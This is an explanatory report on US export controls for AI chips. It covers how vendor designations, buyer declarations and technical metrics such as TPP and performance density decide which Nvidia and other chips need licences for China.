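# Labelling AI chips by intended use: vendor designations, buyer declarations and how they are checked

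## AI chips, how they are sold, and what a label of intended use is

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of artificial neural networks very fast and in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen and researchers began using for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. The games and AI industries have shared the technology since then. Companies such as Nvidia sell data-centre chips for servers that run large workloads, including AI training, and consumer GPUs for personal computers, mainly for games.

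A government that wants some control over who gets large amounts of AI computing power, but doesn't object to sales to gamers, has to distinguish between the two kinds of sale. It often relies on an intended-use label, which is any statement or mark that indicates what a chip is for, whether it comes from the vendor, the buyer or the chip itself. Most use of these labels has been in the United States, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on chips, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

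### Why governments regulate computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to regulate than AI's other two technical inputs, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but nobody can copy a chip. Computing power is also detectable, because large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. Because chips are physical objects, suppliers can withhold them and officials can count them. A small number of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a rule that binds a few companies reaches most of the supply.

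These properties belong to chips in bulk and hardly apply to a single graphics card at home. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy. BIS has shown similar restraint for a commercial reason. When it widened its chip controls, it exempted some chips outside the data-centre market so that the new thresholds would not cover a growing number of them, presumably because ordinary chips also get faster every year (BIS, 2023).

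The separation is still awkward because the two products are closely related. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that some consumer GPUs are suitable for compute-intensive work, given substantial engineering effort.

### One chip from designer to end user

The designer of an AI chip, usually an American company, plans the circuit and writes the datasheet that gives the chip's speed. It knows more than anyone about what the chip can do, and it chooses the chip's name and market, but it usually does not make the chip. *Should We Track AI Chips?* quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, as saying that most AI chips sold abroad are designed by US companies but made in factories outside the United States, which makes it much harder for US law enforcement to notice a diversion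 or intervene.

The design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes what a foundry can find out for itself. The foundry knows the process node (the generation of manufacturing technology) because it runs the process. It can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die (the single piece of silicon) by the transistor density that the node allows. But it cannot reliably judge the chip's speed from the design file, and its contract may forbid it to analyse the file anyway. The foundry therefore relies largely on what the designer says about speed, and BIS believes that some customers deliberately misstate it.

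Next a packager mounts one or more dies, often with fast memory, in a finished component. A customer can order a die whose transistor count is just below the foundry's warning threshold, then pay a separate packager to build it into a product that exceeds the legal limit. The foundry has seen only the die, so neither company can confirm the total transistor count until the foundry hears from the packager.

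BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that changed who has to prove what a chip is. When a foundry or packager exports an advanced logic chip, the rules now presume that it is the most tightly controlled kind and meant for a data centre. As BIS restated the rule in a correction that February, the exporter could rebut the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS approves or authorises, or with a transistor count (in the simplest case, below 30 billion) from an approved packager or a foundry that packages the chip itself. An assurance from the end user is not enough. A rule of November 2026 narrowed these routes for chips from designers that BIS has not approved or authorised, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

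The finished chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches an end user. Feldgoise told Tavenner that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. Companies that help make the chip know very little about who will use it. A distributor knows its own customer but relies on documents or promises for anything beyond that. The end user knows where the chip is and what it runs, but has reason to hide both if it is breaking the rules, though an end user that rents the chip out may not know what its tenants compute.

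BIS is outside this chain and monitors it through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the agency has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. That is a little strong, since these methods have led to several indictments. But one estimate that Tavenner cites, of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, suggests that they miss a lot. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that one body keep track of each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. It suggests BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party for the job.

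### Export controls in plain words

An export control is a law that requires companies to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. BIS keeps a control list that describes goods by their technical characteristics and gives the destinations that require permission for each entry. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, which covers the more powerful chips in paragraph .a and the less powerful ones in paragraph .b. An exporter first works out which entry a product falls under and then looks up the destination.

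If the list requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy of presumed approval, presumed denial or case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the final recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

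A licence exception lets an exporter who meets set conditions ship a controlled item without an individual licence. BIS created one such exception, Notified Advanced Computing, in 2023, partly with consumer-grade chips in mind. An exporter to China needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to object. No shipment could go to a military user.

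US rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools, and they continue to apply after a chip's first sale. A separate licence can be needed for a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, or for an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within the same foreign country. Guidance from BIS (2026) confirms that, for covered chips, the licence requirement can also depend on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and that exporters should continue to seek licences for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Since 19 November 2026, the requirement has also covered shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to qualifying American-owned recipients.

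Renting chips was long an exception to these controls. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not import. The November 2026 rule limits such rentals by requiring a licence for chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

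### How the rules measure a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is the regulatory measure of a chip's speed. It counts one operation, the multiply-accumulate (multiply two numbers and add a third), which makes up most of the work in a neural network. The rule abbreviates the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of these operations per second, as MacTOPS. By industry convention each one counts as two operations. The formula is then

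TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. The bit length is the size of the largest numbers that go into the multiplication. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so has a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Some chips run faster by skipping zeros in the data, and the rule disregards that gain. It takes the peak rate from the highest figure in the manufacturer's own literature, which means that even this measure starts from something a vendor has said.

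Performance density relates speed to size:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern processes use. BIS added this measure in 2023 because a buyer could otherwise combine many small data-centre chips to match the total computing power of restricted ones.

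Paragraph .a of 3A090 covers a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 falls under paragraph .a if it has 400 square millimetres of silicon, which gives a density of 6, but under paragraph .b if it has 800, which gives a density of 3. Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if the vendor has not designed or marketed it for data centres, so a chip's legal status can depend on its labelled purpose. The remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP equals 2,500 chips at 4,800 each.

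### Four kinds of label and five kinds of fact

A designation is the vendor's classification of a product by purpose, made through its design, name, marketing and licence terms. For example, IAPS notes that Nvidia's driver licence for consumer GPUs prohibits their use in data centres. A designation applies to a product line, such as a model intended for gamers, and not to any individual card or its buyer.

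A buyer or exporter makes a declaration about a particular shipment, stating who will use the chips, where and for what. The declaration is partly a description of present facts and partly a promise about the future.

A technical limit is a restriction that a chip's maker puts in the hardware, the firmware (the device's built-in software) or the driver (the program through which a computer operates the device), and that makes the chip worse at an unintended use or incapable of it. Nvidia has limited the AI performance of some consumer GPUs in this way. A technical limit affects what the chip can do, and it counts as a label only because buyers and regulators can infer from it which use the maker wanted to exclude.

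An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or state, which a remote party can check. In outline, the maker places a secret key in the chip, the chip signs a report with that key, and the checker uses a matching public key to confirm which device produced the report and that nobody has altered it. It can establish that this is a certain individual chip with a certain version of its firmware. (BIS's rules also use the word "attestation" for a company's written statement about a chip's speed or transistor count, which is an ordinary document that no device signs.)

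How far anyone can check a label depends on which of five kinds of fact it concerns. Identity is which individual chip it is. Location is where the chip is at a given moment. Configuration is the state of its hardware and software, including its memory, firmware and the other chips it connects to. Workload is the computation it is running, such as training a language model or rendering a film. Purpose is what the owner wants that computation for.

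The maker fixes a chip's identity at manufacture. Its location and configuration can change, but an inspector or an instrument could in principle establish both at any moment. They could also establish the workload of a running chip, though the check would be more intrusive. A chip in a sealed box has a serial number, an address and a firmware version, but it has no workload yet, and its purpose exists only in its owners' plans. The owners can change those plans, so a declaration may be honest when signed and false a year later. Even a full record of the workload would not establish the purpose, since two identical training runs on identical chips might serve a hospital and an army.

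Regulators still base rules on purpose, and sometimes they can infer it. Someone who connects ten thousand data-centre chips very probably intends to run large AI workloads. It is much harder to infer whether the resulting model will serve civil or military ends. The law can also depend on what a person knows. The remote-access control of November 2026 applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the use at the time of the transaction. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies again if the use later changes, even if whoever holds the chips by then had no part in the original sale.

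Avellar argues in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that enforcement requires being able to verify compliance, and much of the disagreement about labels is over which of these facts a government should rely on. Some would let the vendor's designation decide, because the vendor knows its product and its market. Others would disregard purpose and control every chip above a certain performance, whatever its name or marketing. Supporters of technical limits want makers to build the restriction into the product, so that the unintended use fails or runs badly. Supporters of declarations want the buyer to state a use and be legally liable for departing from it. Still others would check chips after sale, by attestation, location verification or inspection, arguing that nothing said beforehand can establish where a chip went or how it was used there.

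## The case for letting the vendor's designation decide

The vendor's designation already decides in one part of US law. The control list leaves out some chips because they are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", a test BIS introduced in October 2023 while otherwise tightening the rules. BIS had learned that certain chips below its October 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips above them, so it rewrote entry 3A090 around TPP and performance density and added a lower tier, paragraph .b. Those measures alone would have covered many gaming cards, and BIS used the designation to exclude them.

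### Note 2 and Licence Exception NAC

The exclusion is in Note 2 to the entry. To qualify, a chip must also have a TPP below 4,800. The exporter of a qualifying chip needs no licence under the entry, even for China, and does not have to file a notice. Another entry on the control list may still cover the chip, and restrictions on particular buyers and uses still apply.

Paragraph .b covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. Note 2 removes the chips in this range that vendors do not intend for data centres, so paragraph .b covers only data-centre chips.

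A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more stays in paragraph .a, but its designation still makes it eligible for Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception that replaces the application with a notice and a 25-day review. The regulation, BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, covers everything in 3A090 except chips that meet paragraph .a and are designed or marketed for data centres. The slower data-centre chips in paragraph .b therefore qualify too, although BIS introduced NAC as an exception for "Consumer-Grade ICs". Among gaming chips, the exception affects only a small number of high-end products, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023), a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

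The exporter must give BIS the chip's TPP and density, with a data sheet or other document that shows how the vendor designed and marketed it. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), the notice must also name the parties and give the quantity, value and expected end use. Even if the chip is eligible, BIS may still require a licence application because of the quantity, the buyer or the use. When someone asked for a list of eligible chips to lighten the burden, BIS declined to publish one for the same reason. Under NAC, then, the designation gets a chip into a quicker procedure, but the outcome still depends a good deal on the buyer's declaration.

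Under the same answers, each notice may name only one ultimate consignee and one end user, and a distributor may not be a party to it. A shop that wants to import 5,000 powerful gaming cards and sell them to 5,000 players has no single end user to name, while a company that wants the cards for its own machines can name itself. The exception is for consumer chips, yet it seems to suit institutional buyers better than retailers. This may be one reason for a vendor to prefer a slightly slower card that needs no notice.

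### What BIS changed in 2024 and in 2026

In April 2024, BIS (2024) split the exception in two, in a rule that it presented as corrections and clarifications. NAC still covers the shipments that require notice, which are exports and reexports to China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. A new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers those that do not, including exports to two further groups of countries of concern and transfers within China. A chip that entered China under NAC can therefore change hands there without a second notice, provided that no other restriction applies to the new holder. Both exceptions now require a written purchase order for every shipment except commercial samples.

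The amendment also clarified that the notice requirement applies to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country wherever they operate. This matched the licence requirement, which had covered such companies abroad since November 2023, as BIS restated in its May 2026 guidance. One notice can cover several shipments of the same item to the same end user if the total stays within the quantity and value the exporter first stated. Those figures may be estimates of future sales.

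Some products, such as certain computers and encryption devices, fall under an older entry on the control list and also contain a chip that meets the 3A090 limits. The 2023 rule accidentally dropped some of the older controls on these products. BIS restored those controls, partly so that nobody could make a sensitive product eligible for NAC merely by inserting an AI chip.

The change that matters most for the designation concerns licence applications. BIS replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review under two further sets of restrictions, those on certain end uses of chips and those on the activities of Americans abroad. The change covers everything in 3A090 except chips that meet paragraph .a and that vendors design or market for data centres. BIS called the items it covers "less sensitive". Six months after the data-centre test first appeared, it was affecting how officials handle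 licence applications as well as which chips need a licence.

Both exceptions were still in force almost two years later, in March 2026, when CustomsMobile's *License Exceptions*, an online compilation of trade regulations, listed them. The rule of November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amends the parts of the regulations that contain the exceptions and the control list, but neither BIS's summary of its changes nor Morrison Foerster's mentions Note 2, NAC or ACA. The licence exceptions that the rule does abolish came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. The phrase "designed or marketed for data centers" also remains in the presumption that foundries and packagers have to rebut. BIS therefore most likely left the test in place.

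If the vendor's designation decides, Note 2 now affects more controls than it did in 2023. The new licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries depends on whether an item is on the list of advanced computing items, and a chip that Note 2 excludes from 3A090 is not on it. The control on remote access depends on the same list. An exporter who knowingly supplied a large data centre that rents computing power to Chinese companies would need a licence to send it data-centre chips, but apparently not gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800, because those cards would legally remain chips for uses other than data centres even after someone installed them in one.

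### One die, four products

Nvidia's specifications are a good test because the company has sold the same die design, AD102, under several designations. The die measures about 609 square millimetres. Nvidia enables different numbers of processing units and sets different speeds in different products, so their ratings vary even though the silicon design is the same.

Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090, a gaming card, at 1,321 trillion operations per second, or about 660 trillion on 8-bit numbers without the gain from skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore about 660 × 8 = 5,280, which is above the 4,800 threshold, so paragraph .a applies. Because Nvidia designs and markets the card for gamers, an exporter can use NAC.

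For the Chinese market Nvidia then made the RTX 4090D, with 14,592 of the die's basic arithmetic units switched on, against 16,384 in the RTX 4090. Nvidia advertises 1,177 trillion operations, and half of that times 8 gives a TPP of about 4,710, roughly 2 per cent below the line. The density is 4,710 ÷ 609, or about 7.7, well above the 5.92 at which paragraph .a catches a chip of this speed. The card is exempt from the entry's controls only under Note 2, because of its designation. If Nvidia sold the identical card for data centres, it would fall under paragraph .a and lose access to NAC as well, which is the strictest treatment in the entry.

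The L40S is rated at 733 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 5,864 and a density of 9.6. Its TPP is only about 11 per cent higher than the RTX 4090's, but Nvidia sells the L40S for data centres, so exporters to China must apply for a licence. The L40, an older data-centre product on the same die, is rated at 362 trillion. Its TPP of 2,896 and density of 4.8 put it in paragraph .b, where NAC is available.

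| Product | Sold for | TPP | Density | Position for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | Gaming | about 4,710 | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | about 5,280 | 8.7 | Paragraph .a, eligible for NAC |
| L40 | Data centres | about 2,900 | 4.8 | Paragraph .b, eligible for NAC |
| L40S | Data centres | about 5,860 | 9.6 | Paragraph .a, licence needed |

The slowest of the four is therefore controlled more tightly than the RTX 4090D, which is more than 60 per cent faster. With a die of this size, a data-centre product falls under paragraph .b at a TPP of about 1,950 (609 × 3.2) and paragraph .a at about 3,600 (609 × 5.92). A gaming product falls outside the entry until its TPP reaches 4,800.

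The penalty for the data-centre designation has since shrunk. In January 2026, BIS (2026) made case-by-case review available, subject to conditions, for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The L40S is far below both limits. But its exporter still has to apply and wait for an answer, while the exporter of an RTX 4090D does neither.

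### Why a regulator might accept this

The test has a practical purpose, even if the table makes it look arbitrary. Without it, the entry would cover some mid-range gaming cards. The RTX 4070, which cost about 600 dollars when it came out in 2023, is rated at 233 trillion 8-bit operations per second without the gain from skipping zeros, which gives it a TPP of 1,864. Its die measures about 295 square millimetres, so its density is 6.3, and without the test it would fall under paragraph .a with the chips that BIS worries about most. A small chip made with a modern process easily reaches a high density, so a gaming card can exceed the limit just because it is efficient.

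The first benefit of the test is that it spares a very large number of gamers, and the shops that supply them, the burden of export licensing. It also spares BIS from processing applications for mass-market goods whose buyers it has no wish to investigate, which would take staff time away from cases that matter.

The test is also easy to apply. An exporter can check the product page and data sheet, and an official who doubts the exporter's answer can check the same documents, so neither needs a laboratory. Under NAC, an exporter who does not know a chip's density can authorise BIS to ask the designer, and BIS says it will probably have the figure already.

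The vendor's incentives also make its designation more trustworthy than an ordinary statement of intention. A company that wants to sell chips to data centres in quantity has to tell data centres about them. It publishes specifications for server builders, certifies the product for particular servers, promises support and quotes performance on the buyers' kind of work. Most of this marketing leaves a public record. To conceal a product's purpose, a vendor would have to give up some of this marketing, which would make the product harder to sell for that purpose.

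Products in different segments differ in practice, even when they use the same silicon. The L40S has 48 gigabytes of memory and relies on a server's airflow for cooling, while the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and is a bulky card with fans, made for a desktop case. Nvidia's driver licence also forbids data-centre use of its consumer cards. A regulator who relies on the vendor's designation can use these differences without having to define them.

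The incentive argument works for a new product that buyers have not heard of, but it is weaker for a well-known one. The RTX 4090 is famous, Nvidia's software runs on both gaming and data-centre products, and a buyer who wants a few thousand cards for AI work can read independent tests instead of relying on Nvidia's marketing. The vendor can therefore sell to AI buyers while advertising only to gamers. This can happen even if the vendor doesn't intend it, because distributors make many of the sales.

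Defenders can answer that BIS limited its trust in the designation, because the TPP ceiling of 4,800 caps the speed of any single chip that a gaming designation can exempt. The H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip that BIS named as an example of those eligible for case-by-case review in January 2026, has a TPP of about 15,800, so a buyer would need more than three RTX 4090Ds to match one H200 even on paper. This answer is stronger for single chips than for large orders, because Note 2 has no limit on quantity. The rule's density limit is meant to stop buyers from making up for slower chips with more of them, but under Note 2 it does not apply to chips with a gaming designation. The defence therefore assumes that gaming cards are much harder to combine than data-centre chips, which the rule's wording cannot ensure.

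Another drawback of the fixed ceiling is that it doesn't rise as gaming cards get faster. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700. Only a small minority of gamers own such cards today, but if the ceiling stays where it is, more of the better cards in each generation will lose the exclusion and fall under the awkward notice procedure.

### What the words cover

A test that depends on a phrase is only as good as the phrase. Note 2 excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed" for data centres, which could mean either of two things:

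1. The chip is neither designed nor marketed for data centres.
2. The chip is either not designed for data centres or not marketed for them.

Under the second reading, a company could design a chip for data centres, leave data centres out of its advertising, and claim the exclusion. The text of NAC strongly supports the first reading, because it uses the same phrase in positive form. NAC is unavailable for paragraph .a chips "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter", and either fact is plainly enough to rule a chip out. BIS wrote the note at the same time, to fit together with the exception, so it would be strange if the same words worked differently there. A chip therefore qualifies for the exclusion only if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

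"Designed" could refer to the die or to the finished product. If it referred to the die, every AD102 product would fail the test, because Nvidia uses that die in data-centre products, and the RTX 4090D would need a licence. BIS evidently means the finished product, since it asks for a model name and for documents about the item, which it described in April 2024 as showing the "intended design goal". This is sensible, but it makes the design criterion weaker than it sounds. The expensive decisions about a chip are in the die, whereas AD102 products differ from one another mostly in their memory, cooling and which units are switched on, all of which a vendor can change much more easily.

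"Marketed" is harder still to interpret. Neither the regulation nor BIS's published answers define it. Suppose a vendor advertises a card only to gamers, but another company buys the chips, builds its own cards with a slim cooler, and offers them to server builders. That company has marketed the chip for data centres, but the phrase does not specify whose marketing counts. If any seller's does, a vendor can lose the exclusion because of what a firm outside its control did. A rule that counts only the vendor's marketing would let the vendor keep the exclusion and leave marketing to data centres to others.

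Workstation cards are another hard case, because the engineers and film studios they are made for may put them under a desk or in a rack. A single line in a data sheet about use in servers might or might not count as marketing for data centres. The regulation also does not address timing. A vendor might launch a card for gamers and start mentioning data centres a year later, after the first buyers have exported theirs.

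Industry had a chance to raise such points when BIS invited comments on the 2023 rule and asked specifically how it could refine Note 2 to release more chips that raise no concern for training large AI systems. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, commented on the rule in January 2024 (SIA (2024)) and later on the April amendments. The questions BIS answered in December 2023 suggest what troubled exporters. One was a request for the list of eligible chips, and another was whether every product that meets the criteria could safely count on approval. People ask such questions when they cannot tell from the text how an official will decide. BIS replied to both, in substance, that it would decide case by case, and its later text for NAC still leaves the phrase undefined.

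The chip's speed determines who decides. Above 4,800, the exporter submits the evidence and BIS has 25 days to disagree. Approval is valid only for the exporter who filed, so BIS may see the same product several times, with a different seller and buyer each time. Below 4,800, the exporter classifies the chip without BIS and ships it. An exporter in doubt can ask BIS for a formal classification, but Note 2 doesn't require it. This is the reverse of what one might expect, because BIS reviews the documents when the vendor's designation only opens a faster procedure, but need not review them when the designation has the larger effect of removing the chip from control.

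BIS could fix some of these problems while keeping the test. It could define "marketing", specify whose marketing counts, or ask vendors to register the designation of any dense chip just below the ceiling. Registration would be a modest burden, since only a handful of companies make such chips and they make few of them.

### Keeping the test until there is a better one

In its 2024 study of consumer GPUs, IAPS gave a more limited defence than any of those above. It accepted that some gaming cards are suitable for serious AI work but still favoured keeping the designation test until a technical test is good enough to replace it. This position is attractive because it holds even if the designation does not track a deep difference between chips, as long as the available substitutes are worse.

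The two measures in the present rule, TPP and density, cannot be used to control the L40, a data-centre card, without also controlling the RTX 4080, a gaming card. The RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,120 and a die of about 379 square millimetres, which gives a density of 8.2. The L40 has a TPP of about 2,900 and a density of 4.8. Because the gaming card is higher on both measures, any rule that controls chips above a set level of TPP, density or both will cover the RTX 4080 if it covers the L40. A technical test that controlled only the L40 would have to measure something else, such as the amount of memory or the speed of the links between chips, and vendors could then design around that measure too.

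The weakness of the IAPS position is that its "until" comes with no date and no standard for "good enough". BIS has been free to look for a better test since it asked for suggestions in October 2023. Meanwhile, the firms that gain most from the designation also write it.

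## The case for judging chips by performance, not purpose

A regulator can avoid relying on those firms by ignoring what a chip is for and controlling every chip above a set performance threshold. Supporters of this approach argue that a laboratory can test a chip's speed on the day of sale, but nobody can test what the buyer will do with it next year. The speed also stays the same if the chip is resold to someone with a different purpose, and a vendor can't change it by rewriting a product page. Under a pure performance rule, the RTX 4090D would fall under paragraph .a because of its density, and nobody would have to decide what "marketed" means.

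A regulator who worries only about certain uses, such as military AI, can still favour judging chips by performance, reasoning that chips below the performance threshold are of little help for those uses. The argument then depends on whether the rule measures the properties that matter for AI work. A chip can be strong in one of these properties and weak in another.

### What each measure captures and misses

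TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, so a chip with twice the TPP can finish in about half the time if the numbers reach it quickly enough. The numbers often arrive too slowly, and large training runs commonly achieve less than half of the theoretical peak.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. It matters most when a finished model is generating answers, because the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters to produce each token (a word or part of one). A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers is 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, which limits it to at most 48 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, reads 4,000 gigabytes per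 second and could reach 57 tokens per second, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

The H20 loses this advantage when an operator serves many users at once, because one pass through memory then serves all of them. Each parameter needs two operations per user, and the H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users. For the H100 the figure is about 295. These figures leave out other uses of memory. A low TPP therefore indicates that a chip will be slow at training and heavy traffic, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the chip can answer a few users.

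Neither TPP nor performance density includes chip-to-chip bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The largest models don't fit on one chip, and chips that train a model together have to share their results at every step, so slow links leave them idle.

Performance density shows how much silicon a given amount of computing takes, which affects its cost. It is a different kind of measure because no AI developer needs a dense chip for its own sake.

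### How Nvidia designed to the limits

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both 4,800 on an early version of TPP and 600 gigabytes per second of chip-to-chip bandwidth. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic performance and memory but slower links. In 2023 it made the H800 from the H100 in much the same way.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
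|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The slower links reduce a cluster's overall speed by less than they reduce the speed of transfers. Suppose a cluster of A100s spends a tenth of its time on transfers that can't overlap with calculation. On A800s those transfers take 1.5 times as long, so the whole run takes 5 per cent longer. If a cluster of H100s spends the same share of its time on such transfers, they take 2.25 times as long on H800s, and the run takes 12.5 per cent longer. Good engineers can avoid part of even this delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and it set aside part of each chip to manage communication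 while the rest continued calculating.

Because such chips trained models nearly as well as the controlled ones, BIS dropped the limit on links in October 2023, so that a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a data-centre chip under control. Performance density closed the remaining loophole for small chips. A designer could cut an H100 into four equal chips, each with a TPP of about 3,950. All four would be below 4,800, but their density would still be 19.4, because dividing a chip reduces its speed and area in the same proportion. To lower the density, the designer would have to use more silicon for the same speed or run the same silicon more slowly, and either makes the computing more expensive.

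The density test also has a gap, because neither paragraph covers a chip with a TPP below 1,600. A chip with a tenth of an H100's speed would have a TPP of about 1,580 and escape control at any density. A buyer would have to connect ten of these chips to do the work of one H100, but the rule no longer measures how well chips connect.

The H20 is close to the fastest data-centre chip that anyone could have made from one die without exceeding the 2023 limits. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 is uncontrolled only if its density is below 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, and lithography machines can print a single die of only about 860. A chip just under 2,400 needs a density below 3.2, and therefore a die of at least 750 square millimetres. Nvidia took the H100's die, which measures 814, and reduced its arithmetic performance until the TPP was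 about 2,370. It kept the H100's full chip-to-chip bandwidth and increased the memory bandwidth, since the rule limited neither.

The government responded with letters to individual companies. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, records new restrictions in April 2025 on certain companies' AI chips, the best known of which was Nvidia's H20. Intel told Chinese customers that chips now needed a licence if they had a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, among other limits. Nvidia's next product for China, the RTX 6000D, was just below that limit, at 1,398 gigabytes per second.

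### Gaming cards or room for redesign

Critics of performance thresholds can argue from this history that a low threshold controls gaming cards, while one that is high or leaves something unmeasured leads vendors to redesign their data-centre chips to fit under it.

The memory limit of 2025 seems to have had both effects. The RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China, had a TPP of about 4,750, just under the ceiling in Note 2, but its memory bandwidth was 1,792 gigabytes per second. In August 2025 Nvidia released a second version with 1,344 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth also doesn't separate gaming cards from data-centre cards. The L40S, a data-centre card, has 864 gigabytes per second, less than the RTX 4090's 1,008, and neither card has the fast links of an H100. A rule that instead singled out chips with high-bandwidth memory, which makers stack in layers beside the processor, would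 leave out current gaming cards, but it would leave out the L40S too.

BIS knew in 2023 that its line needed work. Its request for ways to refine Note 2 extended to the numerical limits and to a more exact definition of a chip not meant for data centres, and it also asked whether technical solutions could justify exempting some controlled chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) offered no new number for the limits, and suggested that an advisory committee discuss the technical parameters. It proposed two changes that have little to do with speed:

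- A mass-market exclusion would release chips that shops sell from stock to anyone and that buyers can install without much help.
- A definition of "datacenter" would describe a facility that gives shared access to applications and data through a complex network of computing and storage equipment. BIS could add technical criteria, as it does for supercomputers.

The first proposal would make a chip's classification depend on how shops sell the product, which is easier to check than the vendor's intention. It would also release the fastest gaming cards from the controls, since shops sell those from stock too. The second would define a data centre for exporters but not specify which chips belong in one.

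The association also objected to the density limit. It saw no security reason why a data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 should lose access to the NAC exception for being too dense, when Note 2 frees an equally fast gaming chip from control altogether. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but BIS could resolve it either by freeing the data-centre chip, as the association wanted, or by controlling the gaming chip, as a strict believer in performance thresholds would. BIS can defend the difference only by arguing that data-centre chips are easier to combine. That depends on links and servers, which neither of its two measures tests.

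The association also argues that if controls cover only the most advanced chips, a Chinese competitor has to make very large investments to win a small market. Extending the controls to less advanced chips gives that competitor a bigger protected market, and one it can already supply. This counts against closing every gap by lowering the threshold, though a trade body whose members want to sell in China has an obvious reason to stress it.

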